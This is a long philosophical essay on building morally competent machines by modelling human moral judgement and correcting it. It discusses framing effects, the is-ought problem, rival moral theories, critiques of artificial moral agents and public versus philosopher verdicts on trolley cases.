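# Building moral competence in machines by modelling human moral judgement and correcting it

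## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Machine ethics is the study of how to build ethical decision-making into computers, robots and other automated systems. It became a field in the mid-2000s, and many of its problems are practical. One example is a program that matches kidney donors with patients. There are always more patients than donors, so the obvious goal is to arrange as many transplants as possible. But several arrangements can reach the same maximum while giving the kidneys to different people, so somebody has to decide how the program should choose among them.

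In 2022 Awad, Levine and colleagues, a group of twenty researchers from psychology, computer science, philosophy, economics and neighbouring fields, published *Computational ethics*. They conceded that human moral decision-making may not be ideal, but thought that one route to morally competent machines might still be to "formalize human moral decision-making with plans of modifying and improving it" until it meets normative standards. This means building a model of how people judge right and wrong that is precise enough for a machine to run, then changing the model where people get it wrong. They found this plausible mainly because many normative systems are already "human-like". The suggestion is cautiously worded and takes up one paragraph near the end of a long paper.

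### What people judge and what is right

The first step belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge right and wrong and how they reach those judgements. Psychologists and cognitive scientists do most of it. The second step needs normative ethics, the study of what is actually right and wrong, which is mostly the work of moral philosophers.

An experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, shows how the two can differ. Participants read that a disease was about to kill 600 people and that the government could choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People preferred A by three to one. A second group read about the same programmes in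 different words: under A, 400 people would die, and under B there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This group preferred B by about three to one.

Only the wording had changed. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, and the gamble also saves 200 on average (⅓ × 600). The result is good descriptive ethics, since it shows that people play safe when they are counting survivors and gamble when they are counting deaths. It is a problem for normative ethics because the choice of "saved" or "die" has no bearing on which programme is right. At least one of the two majorities must therefore be mistaken, but the experiment doesn't show which. A faithful model of these participants would flip as they did, and anyone correcting it would have to decide which programme it should favour, or whether both are equally acceptable.

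Philosophers call this the is-ought problem. Facts about how things are don't yield conclusions about what to do without a premise that connects the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a demolition chief who is about to blow up an old factory when a thermal monitor picks up a heat signature inside. The reading matters only because the chief also accepts that one shouldn't press a trigger that will kill an innocent person. Everyone accepts that premise, so nobody bothers to state it. The premise is harder to find when the facts are about moral judgement itself. "Most people judge that X is wrong" leads to "X is wrong" only if the majority is reliable about things like X, and the disease experiment gives reason to doubt that it always is.

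### Putting a moral view in computable form

Awad and colleagues took their model from the study of vision. David Marr had treated seeing as a process that turns input information into output information, and had tried to describe that process precisely enough to express it mathematically. Engineers could then program parts of it into machines. In ethics, the input is a description of a case, the output is a verdict, and the process is whatever leads from one to the other. Many theories of moral psychology are too imprecise for this approach. They predict that people will choose some option more often in one kind of situation than in another, which gives a programmer very little to implement.

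A single rule is enough to show what the exercise involves. Suppose a hospital decides to give each kidney to the healthiest compatible patient.

- Input: for each patient *i*, a yes or no for compatibility, *c<sub>i</sub>*, and a health score, *h<sub>i</sub>*.
- Procedure: strike out every patient for whom *c<sub>i</sub>* is "no", then find the highest *h<sub>i</sub>* among the rest.
- Output: the patient with that score.

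Writing the rule out this way raises questions that were easy to miss in the English sentence, such as what goes into the health score and what happens when two patients tie. It also lets people run the rule on thousands of patients and look at the pattern. Awad and colleagues imagine doing this with an algorithm that ranks patients by general health, and finding that it disadvantages poorer patients even though the rule doesn't mention money. This would happen because poorer patients are more likely to have other illnesses as well.

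The choice of inputs can itself correct human moral judgement. A model of the disease case that receives only numbers of survivors and their probabilities cannot change its answer when "saved" is replaced by "die", because it never receives the words. It would therefore describe Tversky and Kahneman's participants poorly but, on this one point, be a better guide to what to do. The output can vary too. A descriptive model often returns a probability, such as the chance that a randomly chosen person would call the act permissible, but a machine that has to act needs a decision.

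### Three families of moral theory

Correcting a model requires a standard, and moral theories are the obvious source of one. Three families of theory matter most for what follows, and the example of a broken promise is enough to show how they differ.

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classic utilitarians think breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people, not because of the promise itself.

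Deontologists judge an act by whether it fits the moral rules or duties that apply, so for them the promise itself can be a reason. Intentions often count as well. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) describe a man who means to deceive a colleague about the shortest way to work but, because he is misinformed, tells her the truth. A follower of Kant would still call the act wrong, even though it helped her.

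Contractualists derive morality from what people could agree to. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as the terms of a free and informed agreement. Breaking the promise is then wrong if the person let down could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it.

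In computable form these theories need quite different inputs. A consequentialist procedure needs a forecast of outcomes and some measure of well-being, a deontological one needs a list of duties and often the agent's intention, and a contractualist one needs to know what each person affected could object to. (Surveys of the field usually count virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, among the main families. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that builders of ethical machines rarely use it, partly because it is unclear what a machine's character would be.)

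### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid machines

Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, distinguished three approaches to getting a procedure into the machine. Wallach and Allen kept the division in their later book *Moral Machines*, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

In a top-down approach, designers start from a theory or a set of principles and program the machine to follow it. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, mentions the golden rule, utilitarianism and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as candidates. People can predict what such a machine will do, but rules conflict and need exceptions.

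In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from labelled examples, rewards for good behaviour, or simulated evolution, without being given explicit principles. This suits cases where people can recognise the right answer more easily than they can explain it, but Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that such a machine may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its training data. Hybrid approaches combine learned patterns with programmed principles, so their designers have to decide which prevails when the two disagree.

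The proposal to model human judgement and then correct it is most naturally seen as a hybrid, in which human cases supply a first draft and principles supply the corrections, but the fit isn't exact. Awad and colleagues expected that matching patterns in human data would fail in situations with no close precedent, such as rationing beds and ventilators in the outbreak of a new disease. For those situations, they wanted to find the principles and processes that people themselves reason with and program them in. That is top-down engineering, but the principles come from cognitive science, and no philosopher has endorsed them yet.

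The first draft has also become much easier to get since 2022. Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that researchers until recently expected a machine with moral understanding to need either a hand-programmed theory or values learned from people's choices, or perhaps some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. But training language models on internet-scale text, and then on instructions and human feedback, produced at least some kinds of moral reasoning. A language model will return a verdict on almost any case, but it doesn't provide a procedure that anyone can read and amend line by line, as one can with the kidney rule. This makes the second step harder.

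### Moral competence and moral performance

The stated goal is to build a morally *competent* machine, which is more demanding than building one that gives good answers. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, worked on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence with Google DeepMind researchers for an article in *Nature*. In his version, reported in the UAB Reporter (2026), moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

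May's example is lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A system could get a long list of such cases right because they resemble cases in its training data. If it is competent, its verdict should change with the purpose of the lie but not with the day. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, build a similar requirement into what they call a coherent policy, a mapping from situations to verdicts in which the verdict changes only when the morally relevant features do. The participants in the disease experiment did badly as a group by that standard, which complicates any plan to use people as the starting model.

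Early machine ethics deliberately aimed lower. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) put aside whether a machine could be genuinely ethical and set engineers the task of getting artificial agents to act "as if they were moral agents". That goal is closer to performance than to competence, and it may be enough for a machine with a narrow job. The reason to ask for more is reliability. A system that gives good answers for irrelevant reasons will go wrong when those reasons and the relevant ones favour different answers, and its designers may not foresee the failure.

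Definitions of moral competence vary. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken literally, that could include a system that complies by luck, but the paper's tests assess which features of a case a model picks out and how it weighs them, so the practical difference is small.

An older account divides competence into parts. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, name five:

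- a system of norms, including a sense of which norms apply in which setting
- a moral vocabulary for representing those norms and talking about violations
- moral judgement, which they call moral cognition and affect
- moral decision-making and action
- moral communication, such as criticising, justifying and apologising

Malle and Scheutz illustrate the third with a woman called Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three-quarters of people assume she meant to. If they then learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they no longer doubt it. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room, they conclude it was an accident. A robot with this part of moral competence would have to revise its judgement in the same way. Malle and Scheutz allow that it could still lack other parts, such as the ability to act on its judgements or explain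 them.

They also say that the list doesn't settle what "true" moral competence is. It is descriptive ethics, a collection of what ordinary people expect of one another. The proposal to model and correct human judgement deals mainly with judgement and decision, and much less with vocabulary or apology.

### The order of work

Awad and colleagues describe two stages, "formalize" and "evaluate", which researchers repeat until principles and judgements about cases fit together. This is a computational version of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They admit that the practical steps are still unsettled. *Limitations of Computational Morality* calls the attempt misguided unless it includes an analysis of what the moral concepts mean.

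The approach involves five tasks, and the kidney program would need all of them. The first is to model how people choose between patients. The second is to find the errors in those choices, such as a preference that rests on not knowing what years of dialysis are like. The third is to resolve the conflicts that remain, where the public and medical ethicists still disagree or two sound principles conflict. The fourth is to put the corrections into the system without spoiling the judgements that were already right. The fifth is to test the corrected program on patients it hasn't seen and check that it chooses between them for the right reasons.

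## The case for starting from human judgement

Awad and colleagues give their reasons for starting from human judgement in several different places. Put together, with the last premise made explicit, they form an argument like this:

1. Some machines will have to make choices that call for moral judgement.
2. No moral theory commands enough agreement for engineers simply to program it.
3. People can judge cases that no rule foresaw, and machines will meet such cases.
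4. Many normative systems are human-like, so a good model of human judgement starts close to the standard it has to reach.
5. Developers already train the strongest AI systems on human data, so much of the model exists.
6. People can find what is wrong with the model and correct it.

Therefore, a sensible way to build a morally competent machine is to model human judgement first and correct the model afterwards.

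The conclusion is only about where to begin, so it can hold even if the premises are somewhat weak. A poor starting point may still be better than the alternatives. But the conclusion does require the last premise, that people can correct the model, because without correction the model can't serve as a starting point.

### Whether to build moral machines at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019) deny in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that machines need moral judgement. A heart monitor in intensive care does work of great moral importance, but nobody needs it to reflect on what it ought to do. They want engineers to concentrate on making machines safe, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

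Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that aiming for safety doesn't settle whose safety comes first. A robot triage nurse without enough medicine for everyone has to choose who gets it. A care robot built only for safety might press an unwilling patient to take pills he may be entitled to refuse. A person could often make these decisions instead, but a self-driving car that is about to crash can't wait for someone to decide. Restricting where machines operate helps in some cases, such as a program that only plays Go or a dishwasher that works inside a box, but cars would lose much of their value if they had to stay on roads without pedestrians or human drivers.

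The kidney program falls somewhere in between. It doesn't have to run quickly, so people could approve every match. But it needs a way to choose between equally large sets of transplants, and even choosing at random is a policy about who gets a kidney. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this and say that the hospital makes the moral choice and the program carries it out. That seems a fair description, but the hospital would still want to know how people judge such cases and where they go wrong, so most of the work of modelling and correcting human judgement would remain.

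Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, goes further. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. With more treatment, the father would probably live another ten years in reduced health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, but to see nothing wrong with a man who uses an app to work out his mortgage or follows an engineer's advice about a noisy car. He argues that the cases differ because a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it, so Adam can't hand it over, and any remorse will be his. He also argues that moral advice gets its weight from the life of the person offering it, which is why a sentiment can be profound from a moral exemplar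 and banal on a tea towel. Machines have no such lives, so Sparrow concludes that they can't be moral.

Adam does seem shallow. But Sparrow accepts that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences. If so, a true sentence on a tea towel is still true, and a kidney program can choose well or badly even if it makes no sense to call it wise. Moral competence, as May describes it, doesn't require remorse. Sparrow's argument is a good reason to hold designers and users responsible for what the program does, but a less convincing reason not to build it.

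### Programming a theory directly

Designers could take a machine's procedure for making moral choices from fiction or philosophy. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) reviews the candidates. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. If one person attacks another and the robot can stop the attack only by hurting the attacker, it breaks the law whatever it does. The second law requires robots to obey human orders, but it doesn't settle which order to follow when one person tells the robot to go to the United States now and another tells it to go to the United Kingdom.

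Consequentialism avoids such clashes by giving the machine a single goal, but the machine then needs information about how every option would affect everyone in the long run. Nobody has that information, and a computer might not be able to process it. Counting only some people over a short period would make the calculation easier, but it isn't clear how a consequentialist could justify leaving out the rest. The goal itself can also be dangerous, because the most effective way to minimise suffering and death in the long run might be to kill everyone now.

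Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, found that other theories have computational problems too. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. To see how quickly this can happen, take a plan made up of 50 yes-or-no choices. It has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, about a quadrillion, and each further choice doubles the number. Stenseke analysed decision problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and nearly all of them were intractable. He thinks that the same probably holds for human minds. People nevertheless reach moral verdicts in seconds, presumably by taking shortcuts, and machines could borrow the good ones. (Some of the shortcuts are probably also where the mistakes come from.)

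Simple rules such as "Keep your promises" are easier to compute because they don't require a forecast. But rules without exceptions lead to verdicts that most people reject, such as Kant's apparent view that one mustn't lie even to save a friend from an assassin. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, not harming others, and self-improvement), any of which can give way to another, but he didn't give them weights. Suppose someone has promised to drive a friend to an exam and passes an injured stranger on the way. Nearly everyone would stop for a serious injury and drive on for a scraped knee, but Ross's list doesn't specify how serious the injury must be for helping to outweigh the promise.

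Human judgement looks most useful here, because people's verdicts on many such cases could supply the missing weights. It could also supply things too obvious for a moral theory to include. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) uses a problem called Cake or Death, in which a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. No moral philosopher would discuss the question, because any human reader already knows the answer, but a machine without that background needs somebody to provide it.

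Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the biggest problem with programming moral principles into machines is choosing them, since rival theorists want different ones and it is hard to justify one set over another. Formosa and Ryan are less worried, because every plausible theory condemns killing people for fun, medicine and war already have principles with broad support, and people make moral decisions all the time without waiting for agreement. Their view seems right for a machine with one job in a profession with settled rules, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant. Modelling human judgement doesn't remove the disagreement, since ordinary people disagree too, and designers still have to decide whose judgements to model.

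### What human judgement offers

Rules don't cover every case. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of a woman trying to escape domestic violence whose car won't start because its breathalyser detects that she has drunk too much. They use the example to show that designers can't always tell good uses of a technology from bad ones. But it also supports starting from human judgement, since someone who had never thought about breathalysers could see at once why her case is different. Awad and colleagues point out that cognitive scientists have begun to write down how people make such judgements. One method people use is universalisation, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it.

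A model that can judge new cases may still judge them badly. Awad and colleagues say that when hospitals run short of ventilators, clinicians often ration them by principles that they may not be aware of, that vary between clinicians, and that may contradict each other. A model trained on those decisions would learn the same principles, including any contradictions. Ethicists and clinicians, with help from the public, would then have to separate the sound criteria from the biases.

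The claim that human judgement starts close to the right standard has a similar weakness. Suppose a model of human judgement agrees with a moral theory in 95 cases out of 100. Those might be the easy cases, and the other five might be the ones people wanted a machine for. And if philosophers build their theories partly to fit human intuitions, the theories will resemble human judgement whether or not the intuitions are correct. Starting close to a theory makes the model easier to correct, but it doesn't show that the theory is right.

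The point about training data is mostly about convenience. Even a team that wanted to build a strictly Kantian assistant today would probably begin with a language model, and so would be starting from human judgement. But human data includes more than moral judgements. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Some of them tweeted racist and misogynistic remarks, Tay made similar remarks in reply, and Microsoft shut it down. What people do or post online is often a poor guide to what they would judge right, and only their judgements are supposed to go into the model.

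### The analogy with vision

Awad and colleagues hope that ethics can repeat the success of David Marr's computational approach to vision. They credit that approach with producing both machines that can see and a better understanding of human vision, with each line of work helping the other. Neural networks, whose layers resemble the stages of the human visual system, can tell malignant skin cancers from benign ones and sort objects into a thousand categories more accurately than people can. Algorithms from the study of human vision eventually let machines match and extend human abilities.

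Correcting human moral judgement means extending it, and here the analogy weakens. In visual tasks, "better than human" has a clear meaning because people's judgements can be checked. If somebody labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, it is still a photograph of a dog. A biopsy can show that a program was right about a mole and the dermatologist wrong. Researchers can even identify illusions that fool everybody, because a ruler will show that two lines are the same length.

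Ethics has no agreed standard for measuring a machine's moral competence. Stenseke notes that a calculator can be better at arithmetic than a person, but that calling a machine morally superior assumes that a standard of moral superiority exists and that people can know what it is. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mention this as one possible reason why people are more comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases than with AI that allocates kidneys. A moral subjectivist would say that there is a correct answer about which disease a patient has, but none about who should get the kidney. The problem doesn't depend on subjectivism, since Sparrow believes that moral questions have right answers and still thinks that nobody can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, as one could for an accountant or a mechanic.

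Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm that solves it, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Vision researchers could more or less agree on the problem, which is to work out what is where from the light that reaches the eye, and then argue about algorithms. But moral theorists disagree about the problem itself, since consequentialists look for the best outcome and contractualists look for terms of agreement.

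The analogy therefore supports modelling human judgement much more than correcting it. Researchers can check a model of human judgement against human judgements that weren't used to build it, much as they check a model of human vision. They can't check a correction this way, because a correction is meant to make the model disagree with people.

### From what people judge to what is right

Kim and colleagues object that any attempt to derive machine ethics from human data alone runs into the is-ought problem. (Tae Wan Kim also co-wrote *Computational ethics*, with nineteen others.) Kim and colleagues agree that adding the premise "machines ought to have our values no matter what" would make the argument valid, but say that this premise needs a justification too, so the same problem returns.

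It does, but some linking premises are easier to justify than that one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest two. The first is that the judgements of informed, rational and impartial people are evidence of what is right, even if they don't make it right. The second is that, as a matter of fairness, the public has some right to have public hospitals reflect its values because it pays for them. Neither premise follows from survey data or is meant to.

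Designers should be clear about which of the two reasons they are relying on, because each allows different corrections. If human judgement matters as evidence, a judgement based on ignorance or prejudice counts for little and designers may overrule it. If it matters because people have a right to a say, a mistaken judgement still deserves some weight, just as a badly informed voter still has a vote.

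Kim and colleagues also argue that training data contain biases, so somebody has to evaluate them, and that it would be circular to do so with principles learned from the same data. They add that using philosophers' verdicts wouldn't solve this, because research suggests that professional ethicists' intuitions are about as vulnerable to bias as everyone else's. They conclude that machine learning needs independently defensible principles, meaning principles justified by ethical theory. Their method takes the principles from theory and uses machine learning only for the facts.

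The circularity is real if "the same data" means the very judgements under suspicion. But the principles may not need to be independent of all human judgement, and much of the disagreement about the proposal is over whether any could be. Kim and colleagues hope to derive obligations from first principles instead of conflicting intuitions. Philosophers who doubt that this is possible will think that these first principles also rest on human judgement, of a more abstract kind.

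### Getting stuck near a bad start

Awad and colleagues want researchers to revise a principle or a judgement when the two conflict, but a mistake can go uncorrected if the two agree. Sparrow uses slavery as a reminder that most people can be wrong. Researchers in a slaveholding society might survey its free citizens and extract the principle "give equal weight to the interests of every free person". Because the principle fits the citizens' verdicts, the researchers would revise nothing and end up with a consistent defence of slavery.

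Awad and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the danger. The initial choice of whom to consult and which conflicts to study could shape later tools in ways that are "unattractive, inappropriate, or even dangerous", and the researchers likely to dominate the field come mostly from rich Western democracies. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, gives a reason why early mistakes could last. He fears that using preliminary moral machines would narrow the range of ethical arguments people use. Later surveys would then collect judgements that the first machines had influenced. Herzog's warning is about practical and commercial use; he sees no significant direct threat in research.

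One reply is that every method has to start somewhere. A programmed theory has its author's blind spots built in, and programming it doesn't prompt anyone to look for them. This is fair, but it only shows that the rival methods share the problem. A more useful response would be to build separate drafts from the judgements of different populations, revise each of them, and see whether they move closer together. If they stay far apart, the starting points are probably deciding the result. Convergence would be encouraging, though the populations could still share a blind spot.

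### What resists formalisation

Awad and colleagues also admit that an emphasis on algorithms could lead people to neglect or abandon ethical concepts that are hard to formalise. Charisi and colleagues explain that this happens because the meaning of a moral term depends on context, but a programmer using it in a rule-based system has to choose one clear interpretation and leave out the others. A hospital can easily give its program a patient's age and expected years of life. It is much harder to encode what it means to treat that patient with respect, so the program may use only the numbers.

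*Computational ethics* replies that the framework should work alongside other research, not replace it. This doesn't help much, because if the hospital's program doesn't account for respect, research on respect elsewhere won't change who gets the kidney.

Language models offer a better reply, since they can use words like "respect" and "loyalty" without anyone defining them. But those concepts are then as hard to amend as anything else in the model. Awad and colleagues also leave open how a computational approach should handle values that may have no common measure, such as the greatest good and a commitment to one's own family, and language models don't settle this. Giving each value a weight produces an answer, but anyone who thinks the two can't be traded off will say that assigning weights misdescribes them.

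### Whether a starting point needs a standard

Defenders of the proposal can answer most of these objections by saying that human judgement is only a starting point. But correcting the model requires a standard, and one reason for starting from people was that no moral theory commands enough agreement. If designers have a standard good enough to correct human judgement, it seems they could program it directly, without modelling human judgement at all. Without one, they can change the model but can't say they have improved it.

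A standard can identify some mistakes without being able to decide every case. In the disease experiment, for example, the reversal exposes a mistake without showing which programme is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that most people already agree that moral judgements shouldn't rest on ignorance, confusion or bias, even if they apply this mainly to their opponents. A designer who corrects judgements on those grounds is holding people to their own standard, and can do so without first deciding between Kant and the utilitarians.

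So the reply doesn't need a complete and independent moral theory, but it works only for mistakes that people could detect by a standard they already accept. Slavery is again the hard case. An impartial person would have rejected it, but only if being impartial meant counting the interests of enslaved people, and its defenders denied that it did. Consistency alone wouldn't have exposed the error, but asking the enslaved people might have, because their verdicts would have created the conflict that was missing from the survey of free citizens.

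## How human-like normative systems are

The proposal assumes that a good model of human judgement starts close to the normative standard it has to meet. Awad and colleagues give three reasons to expect this: normative systems often rest on human intuition, follow patterns of human moral reasoning, and capture many judgements that most people share. These reasons concern a system's source, structure and verdicts respectively, and a system can be human-like in one respect without the others. If its verdicts are close to human ones, the model needs few corrections. If only its structure is close, the corrections may be easy to write but still change most of what the model recommends.

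### Where theories come from

An intuition here is a judgement about a case that seems right before anyone has argued for it. Philosophers use intuitions roughly as scientists use observations, and a single invented case can be enough to make them reject a principle.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (2002) tried to refute a principle, accepted by some followers of Kant, that forbids treating people in ways to which they couldn't possibly consent. The principle allows surgery, because patients can agree to it, but rules out all deception, because people can consent only to what they know about, and someone who knows about a deception isn't deceived. In Parfit's counterexample, Deadly Knowledge, a woman asks a friend whether Grey committed a murder. Grey did, and unless the friend lies, the woman will come to believe it. She won't be able to hide this from Grey, who will then kill her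 to protect himself. Parfit thought that she could reasonably complain, as she died, that her friend should have lied.

The argument depends entirely on the judgement that the lie would be right, so it gives anyone who disagrees no reason to drop the principle. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, says that much of moral philosophy works this way: philosophers look for cases where theories disagree and use them to decide between the theories.

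Philosophers disagree about whether to rely on intuitions. PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, which gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, reports 49% support for intuition-based philosophy as a useful or important method and 29% opposition. Kant, for example, meant to derive duties from reason alone. But a Kantian whose derivation permitted torture for fun would presumably recheck it, so intuitions have some influence even there.

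The claim about source is therefore mostly true, but a theory gains little support from fitting intuitions that its author adjusted it to fit. A better test would use intuitions that the author did not use to build the theory, though passing it would show only that the theory describes human judgement well.

### How people and theories reach a verdict

Psychologists have found counterparts to all three families of theory in people's thinking. Levine and colleagues call these kinds of thinking action-based, welfare-based and agreement-based. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives everyday examples. Bob can't afford something in a shop but doesn't take it, because stealing is against the rules. Shoving someone is fine if it gets them out of the way of a speeding train, because the outcome is so much better. Taking coffee from a colleague's desk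 may be fine if the colleague would agree to it, perhaps because they will want some of yours another day.

All three matches are loose. In welfare-based thinking, people add up gains and losses, but most psychological models assume they give more weight to family and friends than to strangers, whereas many consequentialists weigh everyone equally.

Action-based thinking responds to many things that deontologists also care about, such as whether a harm was intended and whether it was a means to an end or a side effect. It also responds to whether the harm involved bodily contact, which few deontologists would treat as important in itself. People may also sometimes judge an act first and let that verdict decide whether they call it intentional, although most philosophers have assumed the reverse order. This is a plausible explanation for the results of an experiment by Joshua Knobe, described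 in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment, says he doesn't care about the environment, and goes ahead. 82% of participants said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, 77% said he did *not* help it intentionally.

The clearest example of agreement-based thinking is universalisation, in which people allow an act if things would go well with everyone free to do it. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit’s ‘Triple Theory’ and its Troubles*, show that this differs from Kant's test. Suppose a man gets a loan by promising to repay it when he has no intention of doing so. If everyone made lying promises whenever it benefited them, nobody would believe a promise, so nobody could gain by making one. Kant objects that the policy couldn't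 exist as a universal one, not that the results would be bad. Ordinary universalisation does consider the results, so it is nearer to rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them.

### Parfit's Triple Theory and its psychological counterpart

Parfit came to believe that the theories themselves were much closer than they look. In *On What Matters* he argued that an act is wrong when it is ruled out by some principle that is, in the words that Philosophy Now's *On What Matters by Derek Parfit* quotes, "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable". He called this the Triple Theory because each part of the formula comes from a different tradition:

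- A principle is *optimific* if things would go best, impartially considered, if everyone acted on it. This is the rule consequentialist's test.
- It is *uniquely universally willable* if it belongs to the only set of principles that everyone could rationally choose as laws for everyone. This is Parfit's revision of Kant.
- It is *not reasonably rejectable* if it passes Scanlon's contractualist test.

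Parfit argued that the only principles everyone could rationally choose are those that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, so Kantians and rule consequentialists end up with the same principles. He compared the theorists to climbers going up one mountain by different routes.

If Parfit was right, designers could correct a machine without first choosing between the three families of theory. McNaughton and Rawling doubt that the usual versions of the theories agree, and they point out that Parfit's versions are often not the usual ones. The more he changes the theories, the less their agreement shows, since "of course they agree if they've been modified to do so". A theory adjusted to fit intuitions has the same weakness. The Triple Theory also leaves out act consequentialism, which judges each act separately by its results and is probably the easiest moral theory to program.

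Levine and colleagues borrowed Parfit's name for a "triple theory" of moral psychology, which describes how people think rather than what is right. They start from an ideal in which everyone affected by a decision negotiates. This would take far too long in daily life, so people use shortcuts. They imagine what the others would agree to, or they go by what people agreed to in the past. Instead of negotiating each case, they also settle on reusable standards, such as a rule against stealing or a rough way of weighing one person's welfare against another's. On this view, rules and welfare calculations are both quicker ways to approximate a negotiated agreement.

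To say what rational people would agree to, Levine and colleagues mostly use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. The parties choose the arrangement that maximises the product of their gains,

(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>),

where *u* is what each party gets from the deal and *d* is what each would have without one. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Ben, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If Ann receives *x* tokens, the total value is *x* + 2(10 − *x*), or 20 − *x*. That is highest when Ann gets nothing, so someone who wanted only to maximise the total would give Ben everything. The product of the gains is 2*x*(10 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 5. Each then gets five tokens, and Levine and colleagues think most people would find this fairer.

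The formula fits other judgements less well. A worker with no alternative may accept terrible pay and conditions, which leaves both sides better off than they would be without a deal. Bargaining theory gives no grounds for objecting to this, but many people do object, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge. Scanlon's contractualism can support their objection, because the worker could presumably reasonably reject any principle that allowed such treatment. So the psychological model and the philosophical theory are both called contractualist, but they don't involve quite the same kind of agreement.

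*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on resource-rational contractualism in June 2026. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that the theory has trouble explaining more judgements than Levine and colleagues admit, including those about animals and people not yet born, who cannot take part in a negotiation. Mullen and Bauman think the theory mainly explains judgements of fairness, which are only part of morality. The reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), uses the commentaries to revise the theory.

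The claim about structure requires only that people think about outcomes, rules and agreement, and there is good evidence that they do. It doesn't depend on whether agreement underlies the other two kinds of thinking, which remains unsettled.

### What the public and philosophers say about trolleys

Trolley cases are the most convenient for comparing verdicts, because many philosophers and members of the public have answered them. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a man can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In Loop, which falls between the two, a man diverts the trolley as in Switch, but the five survive only because the body of the worker on the side track stops it.

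*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. On average across countries, 81% of respondents would act in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers about Switch and Footbridge.

| Case | Public: act | Philosophers: act | Philosophers: don't act | Philosophers: other answer | Act, among philosophers who chose a side |
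|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 63% | 13% | 25% | 83% |
| Footbridge | 51% | 22% | 56% | 23% | 28% |

The last column matters because visitors to the website had to choose between two pictures, while philosophers could decline to take a side. In PhilPeople's *Trolley problem*, 8% of philosophers were undecided on Switch, 6% thought there was no fact of the matter and 5% found the question too unclear to answer. If we leave out such answers, philosophers and the public agree almost exactly about Switch. They differ widely on Footbridge, where the public is more willing to push.

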